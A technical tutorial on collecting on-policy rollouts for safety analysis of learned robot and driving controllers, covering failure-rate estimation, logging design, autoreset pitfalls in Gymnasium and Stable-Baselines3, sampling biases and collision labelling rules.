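# On-policy data collection for safety analysis of learned control policies

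## What on-policy data is and why safety analysis uses it

On-policy data collection means running a controller and recording what happens while it chooses the actions. In safety analysis the controller is usually a learned policy, such as a trained neural network that maps a robot's or car's sensor readings to its next action. Engineers run the policy thousands of times in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. They use the recordings to estimate how often the policy fails, to find out where it fails, and to train a second model that predicts failure. *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines collection as on-policy if the policy that gathers the data is also the policy under evaluation, and off-policy otherwise. A finite on-policy sample can still differ by chance from the policy's long-run proportions.

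### States, observations and episodes

At each time step, the simulator holds a full state $s_t$, including positions, speeds, friction and anything else it needs to compute the next step. The policy receives only an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image or a row of distance readings, and returns an action $a_t$, such as a steering angle and a speed.

The observation can contain far less information than the state. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller to push a guidewire through the veins of the head. The simulator models the vessel, the stiffness of the wire, and the friction between the wire and the vessel. The controller receives the image coordinates of three points near the tip of the wire, the same coordinates one step earlier, the target, and its own last action. It does not receive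 the X-ray image or the shape of the vessel. Real sensors also make errors. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) imitates these errors by perturbing the true state with random noise before the policy receives it.

An episode, or rollout, is one run of the policy from a starting situation to a collision, a goal or a time limit. The scenario distribution, written $\rho$ below, is the set of probabilities of different starting situations, layouts and behaviours of other agents. A failure rate is meaningful only for a specified $\rho$. On the longer of two routes, Robertshaw and colleagues' controller reached its target in 85.6% of simulated episodes in the anatomy it had trained on and in 42.0% in an anatomy new to it. For a robot that sorts objects, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports a success rate of 0.89 under familiar conditions and 0.57 under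 unfamiliar ones.

### A robot that crosses rooms

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room without touching anything. Most rooms are open, but a few have a narrow doorway in the middle. The robot and all its numbers are made up for illustration.

| Room | Share of episodes | Crash chance | Contribution to overall rate | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% | 16% |
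| Narrow doorway | 5% | 10% | 0.500% | 84% |
| All rooms | 100% | 0.595% | 0.595% | 100% |

Crashes happen around step 50, while an episode without a crash lasts 200 steps. Running 10,000 episodes should produce about 60 crashes, about 50 of them at doorways.

The 0.595% crash rate depends on both the robot and the mix of rooms. In a building where 20% of the rooms had a doorway, the same policy would crash in 2.08% of episodes.

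### Failure probability and visited states

The failure probability $p$ is the chance that an episode from the scenario distribution ends in the failure under study, in this case a collision:

$$p = \Pr(\text{the episode ends in a collision} \mid s_0 \sim \rho,\ \pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $s_0$ the starting state. One can ask the same question from any later moment. Let $C(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is a collision and 0 otherwise. The failure probability from state $s$ is then

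$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} C(s_k) \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big].$$

A collision ends the episode, so the sum is either 0 or 1 and its average is the probability of a collision. In reinforcement learning, this is a value function, the expected total reward of a policy from a given state onwards. Here the reward is 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise, so a high value means a high risk, whereas high values are usually desirable. *Real-Time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk* (Wulfe, Chintakindi and colleagues, 2018) treats highway risk this way, as the evaluation of a driving policy.

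The value function also obeys a one-step rule. It is 1 at a collision and 0 once the robot has reached the goal or run out of time. In between,

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o(s)) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s'),$$

where $o(s)$ is the observation in state $s$ and $P$ gives the simulator's probabilities for the next state. The policy enters at every step of this recursion, which is why a value computed for one controller does not carry over to another. For the rule to hold, the state must contain everything that bears on the future. That includes the number of steps left before the time limit and, for a policy with memory such as the guidewire controller, the contents of that memory.

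The overall rate is the average of $V^\pi$ over starting states. For the robot, this gives $0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.00595$. Within a doorway episode, the value starts at 0.10, rises towards 1 if the robot is about to clip the frame, and drops to almost zero once the robot is through.

Partial observation limits what anyone can predict. Suppose that at the first step the robot's range sensor cannot tell an open room from one with a doorway. The true value is either 0.1% or 10%, but the best estimate from the observation is 0.595%, the average of the two weighted by how common each kind of room is. Improving this estimate requires a better sensor or a few more steps towards the doorway, rather than more data.

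The last definition concerns how often each state turns up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when $\pi$ has chosen all the earlier actions, and average over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t$$

This is the state-visitation distribution, $d_\pi$. If episodes differ in length, its natural definition is the expected number of visits to a state divided by the expected number of steps in an episode. Ross and colleagues point out that when the dynamics are unknown and complex, $d_\pi$ cannot be computed and can only be sampled by executing the policy. This is the main reason to use on-policy data.

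An average over steps differs from an average over episodes, though the two are easy to confuse. An episode that ends in a crash has 50 logged steps and a safe one has 200, so the average of $V^\pi$ over all logged steps is about 0.15%, a quarter of $p$. Roughly one logged step in 33,500 is a collision.

### Why an expert's log does not serve

Logs from a skilled human driver or an older controller are often already available, and analysing them is cheaper and safer than letting a new policy drive. For safety analysis, however, these logs lack the states that only the learned policy reaches. In states that the expert also reaches, they record what happened when the expert continued from there, which gives information about $V^{\text{expert}}$ rather than $V^\pi$.

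A well-known bound quantifies the first defect. Suppose a policy learns by imitation and disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert visits. Ross and colleagues restate a result from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell: if each step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. At each step, the policy has a chance of about $\epsilon$ of making its first slip. It may then be in a state unlike anything in its training data, and so may go wrong at every remaining step. As a rough count, adding up $\epsilon\,(T-t)$ over all steps gives about $T^2\epsilon/2$, which explains the square. For the robot, with $T = 200$ and an assumed $\epsilon$ of 0.001, we would expect 0.2 mistakes per episode from a check against the expert's log, while the bound allows 40. The bound is a worst case, though in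 some problems the cost does grow with the square of $T$.

Ross and colleagues also showed the effect in two video games. In a kart race on a track that floats in space, they trained a steering policy on a human's laps. More laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The learned policy often got stuck against one, a position absent from the expert's data. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the training set and trains again. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. The pooled data make a good training set, but they are not an on-policy sample for the final policy because they come from every round's policy.

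*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the general observation to Pomerleau's work of 1988. How badly the error grows depends on the setting. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct control problems in which the system damps out disturbances on its own, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator has an execution error exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its error on the expert's data. They also find that plain imitation keeps the growth limited if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough, and that policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid the exponential growth in these problems.

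These positive results concern training a good policy, and the expert's log still can't be used to measure how often that policy crashes. If the human in the robot example always passes through the middle of the doorway, the log has no frame with the robot ten centimetres off centre, whether the learned policy goes there once a year or every day.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested how well a model's errors against an expert's recorded driving correlate with its performance when it drives itself. The study covered 82 models, each of which drove unfamiliar routes in the CARLA simulator. Two error measures recommended in earlier work correlated with the driving score (route completion, reduced for infractions) at only 0.22 and 0.56. The paper's own measure, which gives more weight to moments when the model is uncertain, reached 0.69.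 That is useful for separating promising models from poor ones, but it leaves more than half of the variation in driving score unexplained, and ranking models is much easier than estimating one model's crash probability.

The version of a policy used in training also counts as "another controller". Many training methods add random noise to the actions so that the policy explores. For example, Robertshaw and colleagues sampled actions at random during training and used the average action in evaluation. In *BlinkMimic* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to follow recorded movements, the training policy is noisy and acts under randomised conditions, while the deployed policy uses averaged network weights. Failure counts from training therefore overstate some problems and miss others that appear only in deployment. To correct for this, the method periodically runs the averaged policy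 under deployment conditions in a separate simulator and counts failures there.

### Three uses and the samples they need

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The third task gives the failure rate, which matters for acceptance and certification, while the first two are part of diagnosis. The same recordings can also be used to train a failure predictor, which needs yet another mixture of data.

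A failure rate is calculated over episodes, which must be sampled independently from the scenario distribution. GS and colleagues make the episodes independent by resetting the simulator each time to a newly drawn starting state, with new noise. This procedure does not favour interesting episodes. About 9,940 of the robot's 10,000 runs are uneventful, and the estimate must include them all.

A failure predictor learns from individual steps, and it needs many that were followed by failure, along with similar steps that were not. Robertshaw and colleagues finished training their controller, then ran it to collect successful and unsuccessful episodes, and trained the predictor on those. *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (2025) does the same for a robot that fits a tool onto a part, using 10,000 simulated episodes of the policy itself. In *Auditing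 a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a public recording of a simulated four-legged robot trotting for 200 seconds (10,000 rows) and found no falls, so a model trained on that recording alone could not learn what precedes one.

Designers therefore often set the share of failures by hand. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), which uses collisions to train the navigation policy itself, has a training set of 200,000 samples with nine successes for every collision. That ratio is a design choice, so the 10% share of collisions is not an estimate of the crash rate. Similarly, if half of the wheeled robot's 10,000 episodes had a doorway, the log would hold about 505 crashes instead of 60. That log would be much better for training a predictor, but its raw crash rate would be 5.05%, about 8.5 times the true $p$.

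Diagnosis calls for variety. Fifty near-identical crashes against the same door frame teach an engineer little more than five would. Corso, Kochenderfer and Lee (2020) object on these grounds to searching only for the most likely failure of an autonomous vehicle, and aim at the whole distribution over failures. They show that if the policy and the simulator are Markov, meaning that the next step depends only on the present state, the problem reduces to knowing the failure probability at each state. Bayes' rule explains why. Among episodes that will end in a collision, the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

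$$\Pr(s' \mid s, \text{collision follows}) = P_\pi(s' \mid s)\,\frac{V^\pi(s')}{V^\pi(s)},$$

where $P_\pi$ is the ordinary chance of that move under the policy. Anyone who knew $V^\pi$ exactly could generate crashes at will, in their true proportions to one another.

The ordinary sample helps diagnose some failures more than others. The robot's 50 or so doorway crashes are enough to show that doorways are a problem. The nine or ten crashes in open rooms may have several unrelated causes, and testing only in open rooms would barely help, because it would raise the expected count from 9.5 to 10 per 10,000 episodes. To understand those crashes, an engineer has to vary conditions in the open rooms, such as the lighting, the floor or the position of the furniture.

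## Setting up, running and logging the rollouts

Before running the wheeled robot's 10,000 episodes, its engineers have to decide which rooms to test it in, exactly which policy will control it, and how anything else in the simulator will move. These decisions determine which policy and conditions the failure rate describes, and mistakes in them are hard to correct from the log afterwards.

### Where the scenarios come from

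Engineers can specify a range for each property of a scenario, take scenarios from recordings, or combine the two approaches. *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (Wang, Amini and colleagues, 2021) combines them in a driving simulator built from about half an hour of recordings from a garage and an hour from rural roads. The simulator renders what a camera would have seen from positions near the human driver's path, so a policy can leave that path and still receive realistic images. The roads and lighting come from the recordings, but the researchers chose the traffic. In their overtaking task, the slower car starts 6 to 15 metres ahead of the learned policy's car and 1 to 2 metres to the side. A failure rate measured on this task applies to those ranges and may not hold for a car that appears 4 metres ahead.

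The shares matter as much as the ranges. Suppose the robot's 5% share of doorways comes from a survey of 200 rooms, ten of which had one. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 2.4% to 9%, and over that range the robot's crash rate goes from 0.34% to 0.99%. Surveying more rooms would narrow this range, but running more simulated episodes would not.

Scenario generators can also shift the mix of rooms by accident. Random placement sometimes puts the robot inside a wall, and the generator has to draw again. If this happens in half of the doorway rooms and none of the open ones, and the generator discards the whole room each time, the doorway share falls from 5% to 2.6% and the crash rate from 0.595% to 0.35%. Redrawing only the starting position within the same room keeps the share at 5%.

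The log should record the values drawn for each episode, because without them nobody can break the results down by condition or see whether the episodes are spread unevenly across conditions. When Wang and colleagues broke down their simulated overtaking results, interventions (in the simulator, any overlap between the two cars) were much more frequent at higher speeds and from difficult starting positions. The result for road curvature was inconclusive, possibly because some curvatures had far fewer episodes than others.

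Logs should record the settings read from the simulator right after each reset, rather than the values a script sends to it. *Vectorized Environments*, part of the documentation for the widely used reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, includes an example in which a script changes the terrain's friction while episodes are running. The new value takes effect only at the next reset. When many simulators are at different points in their episodes, a script that logs the friction as it sends it will log the wrong value for every episode still under way.

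### Which policy is driving

All the episodes should come from one checkpoint, with the network's weights and any observation statistics frozen. Many policies receive their observations through a wrapper, a layer of code around the simulator that rescales each reading by a running mean and spread. If the wrapper keeps updating these statistics during collection, the same range reading becomes a different network input in episode 10,000 than in episode 1, and the log mixes data from slightly different policies.

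When a failure ends the episode early, choosing the checkpoint with the highest mean reward can select models that fail as quickly as possible, according to *Implicit assumption that episodes only finish once max_ep_steps is reached*, a bug report from TUHH, Hamburg's technical university. This can happen, for example, if every step carries a small penalty, since a robot that crashes at step 50 of 200 avoids the penalties for the remaining 150 steps.

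If the same episodes are used to choose the checkpoint with the fewest crashes and to estimate its crash rate, the estimate will tend to be too low. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true crash rate of 0.595%, and each runs 1,000 episodes. The one with the fewest crashes will have about 2.5 on average, or 0.25%, which is less than half the true rate. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs new episodes for the estimate.

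The next setting is how the controller chooses an action from the policy's output. Many learned policies output a probability for each possible action, and the controller can either draw an action at random from this distribution or always take the most likely one. (If the distribution is a bell curve, the most likely action is also the average.) The rollouts should use the same method as the deployed robot, because the choice can affect how often the robot fails. Suppose the most likely actions take the robot through a doorway with 4 cm to spare on each side, while random draws push it sideways with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The random draws alone would then make it touch the frame in about 5% of doorways.

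Software libraries differ on whether they sample actions by default. The evaluation function in Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* takes the deterministic action by default. The imitation library, which is for learning from demonstrations and works with Stable-Baselines3 policies, samples by default. An engineer who keeps these defaults and measures the crash rate with one library, then collects training data for a failure predictor with the other, has studied two different policies. The imitation library also accepts an empty value in place of a policy and then draws actions at random. If the code that loads the checkpoint returns nothing and raises no error, the result is a complete log of a robot driving at random.

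Some policies plan several actions at once. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms whose policies mostly predicted eight actions from one observation. The robot carried out the first four, or all eight, before taking a new observation. The number carried out affected the success rate, and moderate values did best, so this number is part of the policy's definition and needs to be frozen along with the weights. It also affects how to read the log, because the last of eight actions is based on an observation seven steps old.

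### Other agents: replayed or reactive

The wheeled robot drives in empty rooms, but a car shares the road with other vehicles, which must also be simulated. The simplest way to do this is to replay recorded traffic, so that every other car follows its recorded path whatever the policy does.

Replaying recorded traffic works only while the policy stays close to what the recorded driver did. Suppose a car followed the human driver at 10 metres per second, 15 metres behind. The learned policy stops for a pedestrian whom the human had driven past. The replayed car doesn't brake, and a second and a half after it should have started to, it hits the policy's stationary car from behind. The log records a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided, and the collision counts against a policy that may have done the right thing.

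Reactive traffic, in which each simulated car runs its own controller, removes this kind of false crash but can cause the opposite error. If the simulated drivers brake instantly and never look away, a policy that cuts in front of them will appear safe. Wang and colleagues' front car is an intermediate case. A controller steers it along a path generated from the road's curvature, so it drives plausibly, but nothing in the description suggests that it makes room for the car overtaking it.

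Replayed and reactive traffic can each bias the results. The log should record how each agent moves and, for each collision, which vehicle ran into which. An easy check is to rerun the crashes from a replayed batch with reactive traffic and count how many still happen. This gives a rough idea of how many were artefacts of the replay, but it can't find failures that the replay prevented.

Another limit of simulators built from recordings is that the rendered images get worse as the car gets farther from the recorded path. Wang and colleagues' simulator therefore also ends an episode if the car moves or turns too far from that path. The log needs a separate code for this ending because it is neither a collision nor a success, and a policy that is veering off the road is especially likely to produce it.

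### What the log should hold

The log needs one row per episode and one row per step. The layout in the table is sufficient for the analyses in later sections.

| Row | Field | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode | Identifiers | Batch, simulator, episode number, layout | Finding duplicates and episodes that share a layout |
| Episode | Seeds | For the scenario, the simulator and the policy's random draws | Rerunning the episode |
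| Episode | Scenario | Room type, door width, friction, starting position, probability of the draw | Breaking down and reweighting the rate |
| Episode | Policy | Checkpoint, scaling statistics, sampled or most likely action, actions per look | Showing exactly what ran |
| Episode | Software | Versions, list of wrappers, reset mode, time step | Explaining changes between batches |
| Episode | Ending | Collision, goal, time limit, out of range, simulator error, or stopped by the script | Labelling |
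| Step | Observation | The input as the policy received it, and the contents of any memory | Training a failure predictor |
| Step | State | Everything the simulator needs to continue | Restarting from this moment |
| Step | Proposed action | The policy's output, its probability, and the observation it came from | Checking and reweighting |
| Step | Executed action | What reached the wheels | Finding clipped or replaced actions |
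| Step | Contacts | Both bodies, time within the step, force or overlap | Redefining failure later |

Observation and state need separate fields because a failure predictor on the real robot will only have the observation, while restarting the simulator requires the state. The stored observation has to be the one that entered the network, with any noise, delay and rescaling already applied. If a recording wrapper has saved the original observations, the `rollout` function in the `imitation` library by default stores those instead, without changes made by later wrappers, such as added sensor noise. Setting `unwrap=False` prevents this.

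To save space, the same function also deletes by default the dictionary of additional information that the simulator returns at each step. Simulators usually put details of physical contacts in that dictionary, and Stable-Baselines3 puts its time-limit flag there. For a safety log, keeping the dictionary with `exclude_infos=False` is worth the extra disk space.

The executed action can differ from the one the policy proposed because of motor limits or a safety filter. If the log holds only the executed action, a dangerous command that the filter replaced looks like good driving (discussed in the section on reusing data).

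In Stable-Baselines3, a seed identifies only the first episode in each simulator, because the library discards the seed once a reset has used it and all later resets happen automatically. Reproducing the seventh episode therefore requires replaying the first six, unless the simulator draws and reports a new seed for each episode. Since version 1.0, Gymnasium, the library that defines the usual interface between simulators and learning code, has been able to report the seed it chose when nobody supplied one. It reports −1 if other code has replaced the random generator directly, so a logged value of −1 means that the seed is unknown. Seeds can also overlap between batches. If each simulator receives a base seed plus its own number, two batches on 100 simulators with base seeds 0 and 1 will share 99 of their 100 opening layouts.

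The log should include software versions because an upgrade can change the simulated environment. Gymnasium's April 2026 release replaced its Taxi environment, a small test problem, because its rainy-weather option had not behaved as documented. Failure rates measured before and after such a correction come from two different environments.

For the robot, the full log has about 2 million step rows. If each observation is a range scan of 360 four-byte numbers, the observations take about 3 gigabytes. Camera images of 100 kilobytes each would take about 200 gigabytes. Engineers who can't store that much can leave out the images and render them again from the saved states, as long as the old version of the simulator still runs and reproduces its images and noise exactly. They should still keep all 10,000 episode rows, because they need every one to calculate the failure rate.

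### Lining up observation, action and outcome

Once the policy has answered $o_t$ with $a_t$, the simulator returns the next observation $o_{t+1}$, along with any contact that happened on the way. A row should therefore read

$$(o_t,\; a_t,\; \text{contacts between } t \text{ and } t+1,\; o_{t+1}).$$

An episode with $n$ actions has $n+1$ observations. If the robot crashes on its 50th action, there are 51 observations, and the last one shows the robot against the door frame. The imitation library stores episodes in this form and stops with an error if the counts do not match.

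A common mistake is to store each action with the observation returned by the same simulator call. This pairs $a_t$ with $o_{t+1}$, which is recorded after the action. A failure predictor trained on these rows uses information from one step in the future, so it will perform very well on the log but worse on the robot.

Wrappers can also change the timing of observations and actions. Gymnasium has one that delays observations, one that randomly repeats the previous action, and, since April 2026, one that repeats an action for a fixed number of steps. Each can make a simulation more realistic, but the log has to record what happened inside the wrapper.

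Two checks find most alignment faults. The first feeds the stored observations back into the frozen policy, along with the policy's stored memory if it has any. A policy that takes the most likely action should return the stored proposed actions, up to rounding. If they match only after a shift of one row, the log is off by one. The second check restores a stored state, applies the stored executed action, and compares the result with the next stored state. A mismatch means the stored state is incomplete, the wrong action was logged, or the simulator is using unrecorded random numbers.

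### Automatic resets

Engineers run many copies of the simulator in parallel, and episodes end at different times. To avoid idle copies, the software starts a new episode in each copy as soon as the old one ends. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes the three ways Gymnasium can handle this. The table shows what each does when the robot crashes on its 50th action, with Stable-Baselines3 for comparison.

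| Software and mode | Observation returned by call 50 | Where the final observation is | Call 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium, next-step (default) | Robot against the door frame | In the returned observation | Ignores the action and returns the first view of a new room |
| Gymnasium, same-step | First view of a new room | `info["final_obs"]` | First action in the new room |
| Gymnasium, disabled | Robot against the door frame | In the returned observation | The script must reset before this call |
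| Stable-Baselines3 | First view of a new room | `terminal_observation` in the info dictionary | First action in the new room |

In next-step mode, a script that writes a row for every call adds one false row at each boundary between episodes. After a collision, for example, this row starts with the robot against the frame, contains an action that was never carried out, and ends with the robot at the start of another room. Over 10,000 episodes, false rows make up only about 0.5% of the log, but about 60 of them start at a collision, which is as many as the real rows that end in one. The script therefore has to leave out the row for the first call after each episode ends. *The Value of Autoresetting* adds that this rule must carry over between stretches of collected data, since an episode can end on the last step of one stretch and leave the false row at the start of the next.

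Same-step mode and Stable-Baselines3 produce no false rows, but a script that stores the returned observation loses the episode's real final observation. In the robot's log, all 60 or so collisions would then end with a view of a newly reset room. A failure predictor trained on these views would associate collisions with the uneventful start of an episode.

A collection script that applies the rule for one autoreset mode to software that uses another will also record wrong data. *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium*, from the robot manipulation simulator ManiSkill, always sets same-step mode. A script written for Gymnasium's default would skip the first real action of every new episode in ManiSkill and store the wrong final observation. Upgrading Gymnasium can cause the same mismatch, because it reset in the same step before version 1.0 (October 2024), switched to the next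 step in that version, and has offered all three modes since version 1.1 (February 2025). The older versions also stored the final observation under a different name, `final_observation`. The software should declare its mode under `metadata["autoreset_mode"]`, and the collection script can check this value and exit if the mode is wrong.

Observation wrappers can introduce a subtler fault. In same-step mode, the final observation is stored in the info dictionary, where some wrappers leave it untransformed, as Towers explains. The robot's last range reading would then be in metres while all the others were in rescaled units. Gymnasium's current base class for such wrappers stops with an error in same-step mode, but only prints a warning if the simulator does not declare its mode.

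A policy with memory must also start each episode with that memory empty. Wang and colleagues' driving policy, for example, has a recurrent network that carries information from earlier images. In next-step mode, the first observation of a new episode arrives one call after the previous episode ends, and the policy usually processes the final observation again in between. If a script clears the memory as soon as an episode ends, the next episode will start with information from the previous one, such as a crash, still in memory.

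A toy simulator is a good way to test the rollout and logging code before the real runs. Its observations contain only the episode and step numbers, and each episode ends at a step known in advance. Any lost observation, false row or shift then appears in the log as a number out of sequence.

### Endings and missed contacts

Gymnasium returns two flags at each step. `terminated` means that the task has ended, and `truncated` means that something outside the task, usually a time limit, has cut the episode off. Stable-Baselines3 merges the two into a single flag, `done`, and marks time-limit endings separately in the info dictionary. If the robot crashes on the same step that time runs out, that mark stays off, so a safety log can correctly treat the episode as ended by the crash. The imitation library stores every completed episode as terminal, including those that ran out of time. It also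 deletes the info dictionary by default, which leaves only the episode's length as a clue to why it ended.

None of these flags separates a collision from reaching the goal, because both end the task. The simulator has to supply that distinction itself.

The log only has to distinguish timeouts from collisions and reached goals, because how to count timeouts is a question for labelling. Suppose that in 10,000 episodes the robot collides 60 times and, in another 100, stops in front of a doorway until time runs out. Counting every ending except the goal as a failure gives a failure rate of 1.6%. Counting only collisions gives 0.6% and hides the fact that the robot gets stuck in a fifth of the doorway rooms.

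Contacts can also go missing between two time steps. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and the script checks for contact every 0.1 seconds, so it travels 10 cm between checks. A head-on crash lasts long enough to show up. A corner that scrapes the door frame over 3 cm of travel may not. If the robot touches the frame over a distance $d$, at speed $v$ and with a time $\Delta t$ between checks, the chance of catching the contact is

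$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{d}{v\,\Delta t}\right),$$

which is 30% here. If ten of the robot's 60 crashes are scrapes of this kind, the log will show about 53. At 2 metres per second the chance drops to 15%, so on this count a faster robot looks safer than a slow one.

Most simulators compute the physics in finer steps than the policy uses, for example ten steps of 0.01 seconds for each action, so a script that reads contacts only once per action can miss brief ones. Collecting contacts at every physics step and storing them all with the action avoids this. A wrapper that repeats actions or skips observations causes the same problem if the script reads contacts only after the last repetition, and the same fix applies.

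The log should also include the definition of a contact. Wang and colleagues counted a collision in training only when two cars overlapped by more than 5%, but counted any overlap in evaluation. The same driving could therefore produce different crash counts under the two settings.

### The bias towards short episodes

Parallel collection introduces its own bias even when every row is correct. The robot crashes around step 50, while its safe episodes last 200 steps, so episodes that crash finish first.

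Keeping only the first episodes to finish overstates the crash rate when crashes end episodes early. Suppose engineers start 1,000 simulators together and keep the first 100 episodes to finish. Six episodes crash at step 50, and the other 994 finish safely at step 200. The engineers therefore keep six crashes and 94 safe runs, which gives a crash rate of 6% instead of the true 0.6%. In this setup, with $N$ simulators, a true crash rate $p$ and the first $n$ finished episodes kept, the expected measured rate is $Np/n$, as long as $n$ is larger than the number of crashes and no larger than $N$. This is $N/n$ times the true rate, so adding simulators while keeping $n$ fixed increases the error.

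Stopping at a fixed time is more drastic still. At step 150, only the crashes have finished. A script that stops there and discards the unfinished episodes keeps about six episodes, all of them crashes. (A few simulators have started a second episode by then, but these are unfinished too.)

| Rule with 1,000 simulators | Episodes kept | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 150, discard unfinished episodes | 6 | 6 | 100% |
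| Keep the first 100 to finish | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Keep the first 1,100 to finish | 1,100 | 12 | 1.1% |
| Keep the first 10,100 to finish | 10,100 | 66 | 0.65% |
| One episode per simulator, all finish | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |

The rows with 1,100 and 10,100 episodes assume that each simulator starts a new episode as soon as it finishes one. In both cases the script stops after the crashes from the latest round have arrived but before most of that round's safe episodes have. The extra crashes nearly double the measured crash rate after one full round and raise it by about a tenth after ten, so a longer collection reduces the bias but does not remove it.

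The direction of the bias depends on which episodes are short. The same rules would make a robot look better than it is if it either reaches its goal quickly or gets stuck until the time limit. If the simulators run asynchronously, the bias depends on computing time instead of step count, and rooms whose contacts are slow to compute will be underrepresented among the episodes that finish early.

The cure is to fix the number of episodes for each simulator in advance and let all of them finish. Stable-Baselines3's evaluation function does this. In Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.evaluation*, simulator $i$ out of $N$, counting from zero, receives a quota of

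$$\left\lfloor \frac{n+i}{N} \right\rfloor$$

episodes, where $n$ is the total and the brackets mean rounding down. For 10,000 episodes on 1,000 simulators, each runs ten. For 100 episodes, the last 100 simulators run one each and the script ignores the others. The function's output consists of rewards and, on request, episode lengths, so engineers who want contacts and endings have to collect them through its callback, a function of their own that runs after each step.

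imitation solves the problem differently. Once it has enough finished episodes, it starts no more, but it waits for every episode already running. Asked for at least 100 episodes on 1,000 simulators, it would let the six crashed simulators start again at step 50, since only six episodes have finished by then. At step 200 the other 994 finish and stop. The six restarted episodes run on to about step 250. The result is some 1,006 episodes with six crashes, or 0.6%. The method works because every episode that begins also counts, and the decision to begin one can't depend on how it will end.

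The order of the episodes still matters if someone later keeps only some of them. The six crashes finished first, so the first 100 episodes to arrive would again include all of them. The imitation library shuffles the episodes for this reason. Its `generate_transitions` function, which collects single steps, cuts the shuffled data at exactly the requested number of steps, which usually removes the end of one episode. If that episode ended in a collision, the remaining rows look harmless. Setting `truncate=False` keeps the last episode whole.

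With fixed quotas, the bias can still return in one way, when a new episode replaces one that the simulator failed to finish. Physics software tends to fail during hard contacts, because these are the most difficult moments to compute. If ten of the robot's 60 crashes are lost and replaced this way, the log shows about 50 crashes, or 0.5%. The script should first rerun the failed episode from its stored seed. If it fails again, the script should keep the episode in the log and record its ending as "simulator error".

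## Turning collisions into labels

The robot's log records every contact and how each episode ended. To estimate a failure rate or train a predictor from the log, researchers first have to use these records to label whole episodes or single steps as dangerous or safe. The choice of labelling rule can change the measured failure rate by a factor of two, even if the policy's behaviour stays the same.

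### What counts as a failure

If any contact is a failure, the wheeled robot fails in about 60 of its 10,000 episodes, or 0.6%. Suppose ten of those contacts are light scrapes against the door frame. Counting only contacts above a minimum force would exclude them and lower the rate to 0.5%. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), which teaches a robot arm and hand from a single human video, labels a trial unsafe if the robot ever presses against the table with more than 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag. The rule ignores the hand's contacts above the table top, where it has to touch the object it is handling. Peak forces in a simulator depend on the stiffness of the simulated surfaces and the length of the physics step, so a 20-newton threshold may select different contacts in different simulators.

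If the log stores the severity of each contact, engineers don't have to choose a failure threshold in advance. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) records how much each impact changes a simulated car's velocity, which separates a tap in a parking lot from a violent crash. Engineers can then calculate the failure rate at several thresholds from the same log.

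Other drivers also cause collisions, and many benchmarks count only those that the policy caused. The self-play paper borrows its rule from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, where a car is at fault if it was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses more rules. A car is at fault if it drives into a stationary agent or one ahead of it, but not if it was stationary itself. If the contact comes from the side or from behind, the car is at fault only if it was changing lanes. Any contact with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user counts as the car's fault.

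These rules can remove more than half of the failures. *CoSel* (2026) breaks down a driving planner's 44 collisions with other agents. In 17 of them the other agent was behind the car, in eight the car was practically standing still, and in 19 the moving car drove into the agent. The planner therefore has 44 failures if every collision counts, 27 if contacts from behind are excluded, and 19 if contacts while standing are excluded too. In one scenario in this benchmark, a pedestrian runs along the lane behind the car at 3 metres per second and catches up with any car that slows down. If they collide, the car is not at fault under an exemption for contacts from behind, but it is under the pedestrian rule in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. *CoSel* could break down only its own runs' collisions, because the logs of the competing systems lack the true positions of the other agents.

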